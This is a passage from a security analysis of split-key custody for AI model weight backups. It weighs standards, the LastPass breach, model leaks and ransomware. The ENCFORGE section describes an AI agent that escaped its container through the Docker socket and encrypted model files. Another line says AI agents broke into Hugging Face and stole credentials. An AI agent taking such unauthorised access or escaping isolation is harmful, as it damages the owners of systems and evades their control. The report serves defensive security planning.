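The draft also sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity and requires at least one person from the highest level to take part in any operation on the weights. Shamir's scheme cannot enforce this by itself, because all its shares count equally. If two of the five custodians came from a lower level, a 2-of-5 quorum would let those two open the archive. The developer could give shares only to people at the highest level, or split the key between two groups and require a piece from each, as SOPS allows.

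People at the highest level are rescreened every 13 months and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. These restrictions are useful for an archive because former custodians may still hold key shares that work. But the restrictions make it harder to recruit custodians from outside the company.

The draft may also restrict where custodians can keep their shares. It confines protected models and secrets to guarded areas called Red Zones. If a share counts as a secret, a custodian cannot keep it at home or with a lawyer. A developer with only one Red Zone would then have to keep all five shares there, where a single break-in or fire could affect them all.

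### Keys that nobody can recover

RAND's SL5 has an "irrecoverable key policy", which bans "alternative access or key retrieval systems" for any key that protects weights. If someone loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever", and nobody can appeal to a higher authority for access. The rule blocks a common attack in which a thief persuades a help desk to reset a password or finds the master key that administrators keep for emergencies.

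It is unclear whether RAND's ban on alternative access allows a 3-of-5 quorum. On a permissive reading it does, because the quorum is the ordinary and only means of access when the archive key exists only as shares. If the custodians lose three shares, the weights cannot be recovered, as the policy requires.

On the strict reading, the two spare shares are a recovery system, because their only purpose is to let the developer open the archive after some custodians have lost their shares. A custodian who loses a share can ask the others to issue a new set, whereas someone whose only security key is lost has lost the data. A developer who follows this reading would therefore need a 5-of-5 split, in which opening the archive requires every share.

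The strict reading, which requires every share, makes losing the archive much more likely. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance per year of permanently losing a share, and that these losses are independent. With a 5-of-5 split, the chance of losing the archive is 9.6% in one year and 64% over ten. With a 3-of-5 split, it is 0.008% in one year, and 4.6% over ten even if nobody replaces a lost share. The 5-of-5 split makes theft of the key extremely unlikely, but the yearly chance of theft with 3-of-5 was already only 0.12% under the earlier assumptions.

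*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a NIST draft on handling cryptographic keys of all kinds, defines key recovery as "retrieving or reconstructing a key from key backups or archives". This definition leaves unclear whether joining the shares of a split key counts as recovery. Custodians who join their shares do reconstruct a key, but if the key exists only as shares, those shares are not a backup of it.

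The permissive reading seems better for an archive key that exists only as shares, because an attacker gains no easier way in. But if a whole key is in daily use and the shares exist in case someone loses it, the shares are a second route to the key, and the policy forbids them. The policy forbids on either reading a complete copy of the key in an executive's safe.

The policy's consequences are also worse for some copies than for others. A developer that loses the key to one of several backups can make another from the served copy, but if it loses the key to the only archived copy of a retired model, it loses the model. The SL5 Standard has no equivalent rule among its 43 controls, and it lists both secrecy and availability as goals.

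### Looking after the shares

The NIST draft recommends almost the opposite of RAND's policy. It advises keeping several copies of archived keys in separate places, because losing the only copy of a decryption key makes the data unreadable. Barker and Barker acknowledge that this conflicts with secrecy, since each extra copy gives a thief another place to break into or another custodian to corrupt. Requiring a quorum of key shares eases the conflict, because a spare share is not a complete key.

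The draft applies to unclassified US government systems, and other organisations may use it voluntarily. Public comments were open until 5 February 2026. It doesn't discuss model weights, but much of its advice suits custodians:

- **Flash drives:** The hardware may last 10 to 100 years, but a drive left without power for a long time can lose data, which could make it unsuitable for an archive.
- **Smart cards:** These wear out too, so long-term keys on them need a copy on something more durable.
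- **Paper:** The draft allows printed keys, preferably encrypted, split into components or under the control of two people, and kept in a safe.
- **Old equipment:** The owner should plan for the day when the software or hardware needed to read a key is no longer available.

The draft also recommends periodically checking stored keys for damage. A custodian can do this alone by comparing a share with a checksum recorded when the dealer issued it. For each recovery, the organisation should know in advance who may request it, who will be notified and what records to keep. The operator must erase the recovered key from the machine immediately after use, while the archive keeps its own copy. With a split key, that means destroying the assembled key and keeping the shares.

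Barker and Barker say the theft of a key is especially hard or expensive to recover from when that key protects many other stored keys. An archive key that covers many models fits that description.

For keys kept in hardware, the draft describes the four security levels of the US government standard FIPS 140-3. At levels 3 and 4, a secret key may enter or leave the device only if it is encrypted, sent over a trusted channel, or split into pieces. RAND's SL5 requires an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the same standard, but the standard has no such level. A developer buying hardware for its custodians should take the specification from FIPS 140-3 itself.

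### When the duty to protect weights ends

European rules explicitly cover the period after a model's retirement. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out commitments that AI companies can sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, signatories promise adequate security against theft and unauthorised access until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A developer that keeps an archived copy for thirty years must therefore protect it for that whole period, unless an exemption applies.

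The exemption covers any model that is less capable than some model the public can download. It goes further than RAND's point that securing a model is futile after its own release, because somebody else's release can end the duty. If downloadable models keep improving, most retired models will eventually qualify. The comparison could be difficult, for instance when an old model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

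Even an exempt developer may have reasons to keep the quorum, because the stored weights could reveal design choices it still uses and a thief could train a stolen checkpoint further. But the quorum protects the public less once people can download a better model.

Splitting the key also makes secure deletion simpler. Erasing every encrypted copy of a 14 TB checkpoint from tapes, drives and remote servers takes a lot of work, and the developer may miss one. Destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable. Barker and Barker recommend this method, called cryptographic sanitization, for large volumes of encrypted key material. With a 3-of-5 quorum, destroying any three shares is enough, provided that no complete key, readable copy or usable old set of shares survives. A developer should check that the AI Office accepts this as secure deletion before relying on it. Anthropic has promised to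 keep retired models, which limits its use of this option.

Easy deletion is also a danger, because three custodians who act together, or who are all careless, can destroy a model the company wanted to keep.

### What developers have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the attackers that define RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it treats leaks as a separate way for weights to escape. According to the SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

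A developer's public promises can be too general to show how it protects backups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one provider's plan to adopt measures based on RAND's study once its models become proficient in certain dangerous areas. The provider promises "strong access controls and strong authentication mechanisms" and says theft will become extremely difficult, first for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The quoted passage does not specify a number of approvers or mention backup keys. The review gave the provider 0% for quantitative security thresholds because its thresholds contained no numbers.

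In the SL5 draft, which allows split keys, Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind for their contributions. They add that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. These contributions are not evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google splits the key to any stored model.

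A public promise of two-person approval would not be evidence of a split key, because a software rule could satisfy it. To show that its backups have this stronger protection, a developer would have to disclose whether a complete key exists between recoveries, who could change how many approvals are required, and whether the same rule covers old checkpoints and retired models. It could publish all of this without naming the custodians or revealing where they keep their shares.

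## Stolen backups and one employee's keys: LastPass, 2022

In 2022, a thief used keys taken from one engineer's account to steal customer backups from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The thief was after passwords, not model weights, but LastPass encrypted its backups in two layers, much as a weight archive would be, so we can work out where a split key would have stopped the theft.

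The fullest account is the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which the UK's data protection regulator fined the company. LastPass ran its service from its own data centres and used Amazon's cloud storage only for backups. Reading those backups took three secrets:

- A storage key encrypted the backups. LastPass kept this key, itself encrypted, in a source code repository.
- A decryption key unlocked the storage key. Four senior engineers each had it in their work password vault.
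- An access key let its holder log in to the Amazon storage. The engineer whom the thief targeted had this in the same vault.

In this report's terms for model weights, the storage key was a data key and the decryption key was an archive key. Four people each held a complete copy of the archive key.

### Two break-ins

On 11 August 2022, a security alert led LastPass to a software developer's company laptop. A thief had used the developer's successful login, including its second authentication step, to enter the company's development systems. The thief copied 14 of about 200 code repositories and got an encrypted storage key. LastPass thought the key was still safe because only four people could decrypt it.

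On 12 August the thief broke into the home computer of one of those four. The engineer was running a version of Plex, a media streaming program, that had a known serious flaw. The thief used the flaw to install software that recorded keystrokes, and captured the engineer's master password. The thief got past the second login check with a stolen cookie that marked the device as trusted. Like many colleagues, the engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work one, so one password opened both.

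LastPass replaced its access keys between 16 and 18 August. This didn't help, because the thief exported the contents of the engineer's vault on 20 August.

Accounts differ on when the copying began. The ICO, relying on Amazon's logs, dates the copying to between 19 August and 22 September. A LastPass report quoted by Alberta's privacy regulator, the Alberta OIPC, gives 8 to 22 September. Even in two weeks, an attacker could copy 2 TB of weights at 13 megabits per second, a speed many home connections can reach.

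Amazon's system raised an alert on 15 October, three weeks after the copying ended. The alert went to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at LastPass's sister company, and LastPass's own security team did not hear of it until 2 November.

### What the thief could read

The thief obtained the email addresses of 1.6 million UK customers in readable form, and the names, phone numbers or home addresses of some of them. The thief also copied the vaults of 1.2 million UK customers. Each vault had a further layer of encryption, with a key that the customer's device calculates from a master password. LastPass never held those passwords, so the thief had to guess them.

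LastPass's chief executive told customers in *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022) that guessing a master password would take millions of years if they had used the default settings, but some customers had weaker protection. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes a series of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts from people who had stored their wallets' recovery phrases in LastPass, many of them long-standing customers with fairly simple master passwords. A US Secret Service agent wrote in a court filing that investigators had probable cause to link the same attackers to a $150 million theft in January 2024. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites an independent investigator's estimate that thieves took another $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024.

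LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity that it knew of no conclusive evidence connecting any of these thefts to the breach, and the ICO saw no evidence that anyone had decrypted a vault. But the ICO's case covered only individual customers in the UK. The researchers who studied the cryptocurrency thefts found none of the hacked email or phone accounts that usually come before such a theft. Thieves probably did open some of the weaker vaults, in some cases more than two years after copying them.

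The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 on 20 November 2025, less than half the £2.7 million it first proposed. A month later LastPass agreed to pay at least $8.2 million to settle US claims, plus up to $16.25 million for lost cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025). The company denied wrongdoing. Silvestre's *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (2026) reports a separate Canadian settlement of US$3 million.

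The ICO faulted LastPass for letting engineers open their work vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal accounts. It accepted that company devices would not have removed the risk, since the developer in the first break-in was using one. Neither fault concerns how many people were needed to open the backups. When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they identify risks. LastPass had already restricted the decryption key to four people, but the thief had to compromise only one of them to get it.

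### The same attack on a 3-of-5 archive key

Suppose an AI developer suffers the same two break-ins. It encrypts its weights with the public half of an archive key before uploading them. Five custodians hold shares of the private half offline, and one of them is the engineer with the vulnerable home computer.

| Thief's step | LastPass in 2022 | Weight archive with a 3-of-5 key |
|---|---|---|
| Enter through a developer's laptop | Gets the encrypted storage key | Gets the encrypted data key |
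| Open an engineer's vault from a home computer | Gets the decryption key and the access key | Gets the access key |
| Copy the backups | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Unlock the backups | Succeeds, except for the customers' vaults | Fails for lack of three shares |

Split-key custody would have stopped only the last step of the attack. Even if the engineer had broken the rules and saved a share in the vault, the thief would still have needed two more shares.

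The breach also supports the earlier warning about keeping every share in one password manager. According to the LastPass report quoted by the Alberta OIPC, the thief exported the engineer's own entries and the contents of shared folders, so five shares in one of those folders would have given the thief a quorum.

LastPass used split keys for some business customers, who logged in through their employer's system instead of choosing a master password. For them, software built a hidden master password from two or more random strings stored in different places. Toubba told these customers in December 2022 that the thief had none of the pieces. A later notice, *03-01-2023* (Toubba, 2023), reported that another stolen backup had contained a piece called K2, and that the thief also had the key to that backup. K2 could not open a vault alone, but the thief had one fewer piece to find. A custodian's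 share could leak the same way if the custodian typed it into a laptop that the company backs up every night.

A thief who steals the weight archive gets the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, and can keep both indefinitely. But guessing a key is much harder than guessing a LastPass customer's password. A machine that makes a million guesses a second can try all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in 58 hours, but would need more than 10⁶³ years to try every 256-bit key. If the developer stores the custodians' private keys beside the backup and protects them only with passwords, however, the thief can guess those passwords instead.

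A thief may also learn something from whatever the developer left unencrypted. LastPass had not encrypted the web addresses in its customers' vaults, so the thief could see which sites each customer used. File names that identify a model, or a readable description of its architecture, would similarly let a thief see which encrypted files were worth pursuing.

A thief's obvious next move would be to go after more custodians. According to Toubba's 2023 notice, the LastPass thief used information from the first break-in to choose targets for the second, so a thief could use a list of custodians found in the company's internal documents in the same way. A thief could also send the custodians a convincing fake restore request, try to steal the served copy instead, or hide on the recovery machine and wait for a restore.

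If the developer discovers the theft, it can still make the stolen copy useless, which LastPass could not do once the thief had the keys. The developer makes a new backup from the served copy, with a new data key and a new archive key. It also makes new backups of any other models under the old archive key. After checking that the new backups work, the custodians destroy the old shares, and nobody can then unlock the thief's copy without breaking the encryption. A retired model has no served copy, so the custodians have to open the old backup to make a new one, and the thief may be waiting for them to do that.

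### A stolen disk, a compromised key holder and a watched restore

People often describe all thefts of backups as one risk, but a quorum helps against only some of them.

Ordinary encryption stops a thief from reading a disk or tape taken from a data centre, or a drive taken from a courier, as long as the key is stored somewhere else. The protection fails if the key is on the same disk, for example in a settings file that the backup includes. It doesn't matter whether one person holds the key or five people share it, so a developer worried only about lost drives doesn't need a quorum to keep their contents secret. LastPass's backups were encrypted in storage, which would have stopped someone who carried off Amazon's disks from reading them, but didn't stop someone who logged in with the right keys.

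LastPass faced a different problem, which is that one key holder may be dishonest or compromised. Any of the four engineers with the decryption key could have misused it, even without malware. Under the earlier assumptions, a thief has a 19% chance per year of getting a key that four people each hold whole, compared with 0.12% for a 3-of-5 key. Splitting the key only works this well if custodians can't bypass the split, for example by administering the recovery machine. Requiring a quorum to decrypt the backup also doesn't restrain an employee who can read the served copy every day.

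An intruder who moves through a company's network collecting passwords and keys also can't collect shares that are kept offline. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to an OpenAI update cited by The Decoder.

A quorum does not stop a thief who already has access to the recovery machine when the custodians arrive. The custodians check the request, contribute their shares and unlock the weights, and the thief copies the result. In the first LastPass break-in, the developer similarly passed the login checks honestly, and the thief used the resulting access. A limit on outgoing data would probably not reveal the theft if the thief already had the encrypted weights and took only the data key. Threshold decryption would keep the archive key off the machine, but the thief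 would still get the model being restored.

The defence has to be a clean machine. For a test restore, or to examine a retired model, the custodians can use a newly installed computer with no network connection and wipe it afterwards. This is harder after a real disaster, because the weights have to reach the machines that will serve the model, and those must be clean too. The developer can also hold some drills with a dummy file that has its own archive key, so that the custodians practise the procedure without exposing any weights, though the real backup still needs an occasional test.

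## Leaks a split backup key would not have stopped: LLaMA, Miqu and the Google trade-secrets case

The LastPass thief targeted backups, but the two best-known leaks of model weights began with copies that developers had given to outsiders. A third case, the theft of confidential AI files from Google, involved no weights but shows how much an employee can take through ordinary access. A split key on the developers' backups would not have prevented any of the three.

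### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) noted that Meta, unlike other developers, let approved researchers download the model. According to CyberScoop, Meta approved researchers case by case and gave them the weights, which they could adapt for any purpose.

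In March someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the web forum 4chan. Copies soon spread through torrents, which let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's code page for the model.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks. If so, Meta had handed out the leaked copy, and the recipient had permission to download and run the model, though presumably not to publish it. The magazine also reported that Meta did not seem to have acted in the first few days.

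A 3-of-5 quorum on Meta's backups would not have stopped the leak, because the researchers already had readable weights. Meta required approval for access, but approving a recipient does not control what they do with the file. Meta could have kept control by running the model on its own servers and letting researchers query it, though this would have ruled out some kinds of research. Once the torrents had spread, the weights in Meta's backups were no longer secret.

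### Miqu, January 2024

A model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan in January 2024. Some users suspected that the French developer Mistral had leaked it deliberately, since the company was known for releasing models without announcement. In a post on X quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, instead blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". This is the company's own account, and Mensch did not name the customer or the employee.

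Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked and quantised. Quantising stores a model's weights as shorter, less precise numbers. The "70B" in the name stands for 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each but 35 GB at 4 bits. A developer that watches for very large transfers could therefore miss a quantised copy that is still good enough to use.

The customer had Mistral's permission to use the model, and its employee evidently had enough access to copy the files. The leak did not involve Mistral's backups. As with LLaMA, to prevent the leak, Mistral would have had to keep the weights on its own machines or choose its customers more carefully. The watermark could help identify who was responsible but could not undo the leak.

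The Miqu leak does give one reason to protect archives, because it suggests that a model can still be worth stealing after its developer has moved on to a newer one. Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Yet The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests by users, and beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

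### Google's AI files, 2022–2023

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded the material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. He was still at Google in December 2023, eight months after the copying ended, which suggests the company did not notice the copying for some time.

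The files were documents about Google's AI supercomputing technology, not model weights. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026).

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade-secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of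 the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which he did not consider proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing the conviction. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

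A quorum would not have helped Google, because engineers need to read technical documents every day. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped much either, because documents are so much smaller than weights. Even at 1 MB per page, enough for diagrams, 2,000 pages would come to 2 GB, a thousandth of the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model.

The nearest equivalent with weights would be a researcher who copies a checkpoint that the custodians have opened for an approved experiment. The developer would then depend on restricting what the researcher's machine can send out.

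An insider may not need files to steal a company's secrets. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology. The allegation does not involve weights.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No known public report from 2025 or 2026 traces stolen weights to a backup or archive. The list of reported incidents is short and probably incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The clearest case since then is a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses.

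Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. At first it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the intruder had reached passwords, keys, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links the incomplete models to this first break-in.

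The second break-in happened on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The company said the intruder ran an unauthorised workload on those machines, which exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

Fireworks attributed the early October attack to a financially motivated group. It said the breaches were part of a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. The attackers may therefore not have been after the weights. Since Fireworks' business is open models, the weights were probably versions of downloadable models that customers were adapting for their own use, rather than a leading developer's secret model.

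The published accounts do not make clear whether the "incomplete" weights came from unfinished training runs or were only some of a model's files. The difference matters because a split key could have kept old, unused checkpoints unreadable, but not the latest checkpoint of a run in progress. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. The move suggests that the working systems may have had a weakness, but it does not establish where the files were.

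The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides even less evidence about stored weights. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

### Are backups the wrong place to spend effort?

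A sceptic could fairly conclude from these cases that split backup keys solve a problem developers do not have. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks came from copies in use outside the companies that made the models, Ding copied working documents, and the Fireworks intruder used valid credentials on live systems. Developers might use their time better by reducing the number of people who can copy readable weights than by finding custodians and rehearsing recoveries.

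This is a good argument that a developer with a model in service should first deal with giving weights to customers or letting hundreds of employees copy them. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing about backups, partly because so few leaks are known. Only the LLaMA and Miqu cases involve leaked weights whose origin is reasonably clear, and two cases are weak evidence of how thefts usually happen.

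Suppose backups account for a fixed share of all weight thefts, the thefts are independent, and each is equally likely to become public. The middle column shows the chance that neither of two known thefts came from a backup. The last column shows how many thefts would have to be known for the chance that none came from a backup to fall below 5%.

| Backups' share of all thefts | Chance that two known thefts include none from a backup | Known thefts needed |
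|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 25% | 56% | 11 |
| 50% | 25% | 5 |

Even if half of all thefts came from backups, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two known cases did. The sample is also biased, because the LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known when someone posted the weights online, and a thief who wants to use a model privately has no reason to do that. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers would not profit from offering a stolen model to the public, since even a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. Thieves with other aims would probably keep the theft secret.

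Undetected thefts could involve served copies too, so the possibility of such thefts does not by itself show that backups are a common target. Defenders of split keys must also argue that thefts from archives are harder to notice. This is plausible, since few people look at an archive, and LastPass's security team learned of its stolen backups weeks after the copying had ended. But it is true mainly when nobody checks the archive's alarms. Almost any attempt to read an archive is unusual, so a simple alarm could catch a theft that would be hard to spot among a served copy's constant traffic.

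The public record could greatly understate thefts from backups if they become public less often than other thefts. For example, if half of all thefts came from backups, but only 10% of those became public compared with 50% of the rest, backups would account for one in six known thefts. There would then be a 69% chance that neither of two known cases involved a backup. The theft and disclosure rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

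Defenders can also point out that as the served copy gets harder to steal, thieves have more reason to target a backup whose key isn't split. Since thieves can also switch from backups to the served copy, this favours fixing the worst weaknesses elsewhere before protecting backups, or doing both at once if the work doesn't need the same people. This order doesn't apply to a retired model with no served copy left.

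Companies that lose weights could settle much of this disagreement by disclosing which copy the thief reached and who could decrypt it. Fireworks, for example, could say, without identifying the customers involved, whether its incomplete weights came from running jobs, old checkpoints or backups.

Developers could also put a different hidden mark in each copy, including the archived one, so that they could trace a leaked file to the copy it came from. They already mark copies they hand out, as with the identifier in LLaMA and the watermark in Miqu. But a mark inside the weights changes them slightly, which may be unacceptable in an archive meant to preserve a model exactly. The mark also helps only if someone finds the stolen copy.

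An outside auditor could look for undetected thefts by checking several years of storage logs for unexplained downloads of archived files. The logs would have to be protected from anyone who could steal the files, because a thief could otherwise erase the evidence.

Developers could learn which route is easiest before a real theft by hiring testers to try to obtain a harmless dummy model by any route, starting sometimes as outsiders and sometimes as ordinary employees. The dummy would need a served copy and a backup with the same protections as the real ones, including an unsplit key if that is the current practice. If testers at several companies rarely succeeded through the backup, the sceptic would have a strong case for spending the effort elsewhere. Frequent success through the backup would make a split key worth the trouble, even without a known theft from an archive.

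## Ransomware aimed at model files: ENCFORGE, July 2026

The people behind the LastPass, LLaMA and Miqu incidents copied files and left the originals alone. On 20 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attacker who wanted to make model files unusable and charge the owner to restore them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes the ransomware, called ENCFORGE, and the AI agent that tried to run it.

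Sysdig calls the attacker JADEPUFFER. It entered through Langflow, an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Older versions have a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year earlier, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

Langflow was running in a container, which should isolate a program from the rest of the host machine. The agent searched the container for passwords and keys, then tried to download ENCFORGE, but the download failed. The container had access to the Docker socket, the channel through which the host's container software takes commands. Any program that can write to this socket can start a new container with the host's whole disk attached. The agent wrote six scripts, fixing faults as it went, and had a working route to the host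 in 5 minutes and 24 seconds. It then ran a trial scan and started the encryption.

A person probably directed the agent. On 1 July, Sysdig had reported an earlier JADEPUFFER attack, and Clark later explained that a human had set up its infrastructure and chosen the victim (ITPro, *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*). Someone had also obtained the database credentials separately and supplied them (HSToday, *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*). Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a similar mix of human and AI work in a ransomware case that the security firm Bitdefender published in November 2026.

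### What ENCFORGE does to a model

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including checkpoints from the main training frameworks, the safetensors and GGUF formats for weights, and several formats for training data. The operator can add more, and the help text gives the example of LoRA adapters, which are small files that customise a larger model. Clark takes this as a sign that the author designed ENCFORGE for AI systems.

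ENCFORGE uses the same kind of two-layer encryption as a weight archive, but the attacker holds the private key instead of the owner. It encrypts only parts of each file, which is faster and still makes the file unusable.

Sysdig saw no data theft. ENCFORGE has no networking code, so it cannot send files, and Sysdig found no site for publishing stolen data. JADEPUFFER could only withhold a victim's files, while many ransomware groups also threaten to leak them.

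Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned model (an existing model that a company has trained further for its own purposes) would cost $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks and gives no breakdown of the figure. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding a leading model, since even $500,000 is less than 1% of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

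Clark writes that owners cannot restore encrypted model files, but acknowledges that a backup, if there is one, restores the model as it was on the backup's date. The owner then loses only the work done since, which Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* puts at weeks or months in many cases. A split key need not lengthen this gap, since nightly backups can run without the custodians.

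### Was the server a decoy?

The server was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave exposed to watch attackers, but Sysdig has not confirmed this. Clark (2026) writes in *JADEPUFFER*, the report on the earlier attack through the same server, that the agent responded to "planted" text and that a stolen credentials file landed "inside the jail", where Sysdig logged it. Sysdig also used honeypots to observe attacks on a different Langflow flaw, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. This server was still vulnerable when JADEPUFFER returned, after Sysdig had published its first findings. A real owner would presumably have fixed it by then.

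In the earlier attack, the agent also damaged a separate production database, which Clark treats as belonging to a real victim. Clark mentions no second target in the ENCFORGE attack.

If the server was a decoy, the attack probably destroyed no model that anyone needed. If it was real, the damage is unknown, because Sysdig did not publish how many files were encrypted, as The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI* (2026) notes. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes significant financial harm, but Sysdig's findings do not support that. ENCFORGE is good evidence that someone has built a tool for destroying model files and tried to use it, but not of how often developers lose models this way.

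### Destroying a backup requires no key

A 3-of-5 quorum for reading a backup hinders a thief, who needs the key, but gives no protection against an attacker who wants to destroy the backup. That attacker needs only write access to the storage to delete the encrypted file or encrypt it a second time. If the file is encrypted again, the custodians' archive key decrypts only the inner layer, and the attacker has the key to the outer one.

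The attacker can lock the custodians out of terabytes of weights by damaging only the encrypted data key stored beside them, which takes up a few thousand bytes at most. Because nobody can use the encrypted data key without a quorum, the developer can easily guard against this by keeping spare copies of it in many places, including with each custodian.

Backups are often within an intruder's reach. In the earlier attack, the agent found a storage server that still accepted its default username and password, and listed its contents, including backups and machine-learning files. The agent was looking for credentials, and the files may have been bait, but the account it used could probably have deleted them. ENCFORGE also contains code for deleting Windows' built-in recovery snapshots, although the version Sysdig found was for Linux.

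### Offline copies, deletion locks and deletion quorums

Clark recommends keeping offline or immutable snapshots of models, meaning copies that are disconnected or that nobody can change.

Ransomware can't reach a disconnected drive. A backup drive is exposed while someone connects it to write a new backup, so a developer should alternate between at least two drives and never connect both at once. The developer should also keep older backups, in case the newest one contains files that the attacker had already encrypted. A retired model is easier to protect this way because its weights never change, so its drive can stay disconnected except for occasional checks.

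A deletion lock protects a copy that stays online. The developer sets an expiry date when it writes the file, and the storage system refuses to delete or overwrite the file before then. Administrators must not be able to shorten the lock, because the intruder may have an administrator's password. Even a strict lock does not stop someone from physically destroying the disks. The developer should also find out what the storage provider does with locked files if somebody closes the account.

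The lock has to last longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden. LastPass's security team learned of its stolen backups 75 days after the copying began, by the ICO's dates. An intruder with that much time could stop new backups, wait for a 30-day lock to expire, and delete the last good copy. Longer locks require more storage. Nightly copies of a 14 TB checkpoint under a 90-day lock add up to 1,260 TB, while weekly copies take about 180 TB. Nobody can erase a locked copy early, even to meet a legal duty, but if the copy has its own archive key, custodians can make it unreadable by destroying their shares of that key.

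For a copy meant to last decades, the developer can require a separate quorum to approve any deletion. Shamir's scheme cannot enforce this, because deleting a file does not require a secret that could be split. The storage system has to enforce the rule, for instance by accepting a deletion command only if four of five people have signed it. Deletion is rarely urgent, so this quorum can be larger than the one for reading, and the system can add a month-long waiting period during which anyone may object.

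Whoever controls the storage system may still be able to bypass the rule. Keeping copies at three sites, under three administrators who have no power over one another's storage, gives stronger protection. If each site has an independent 5% chance per year of losing its copy to an intruder, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.0125%. The chance that a thief gets at least one encrypted copy rises from 5% to 14%, but the thief still needs three key shares to read it. A split key therefore helps against destruction indirectly, by making it safer to keep more copies.

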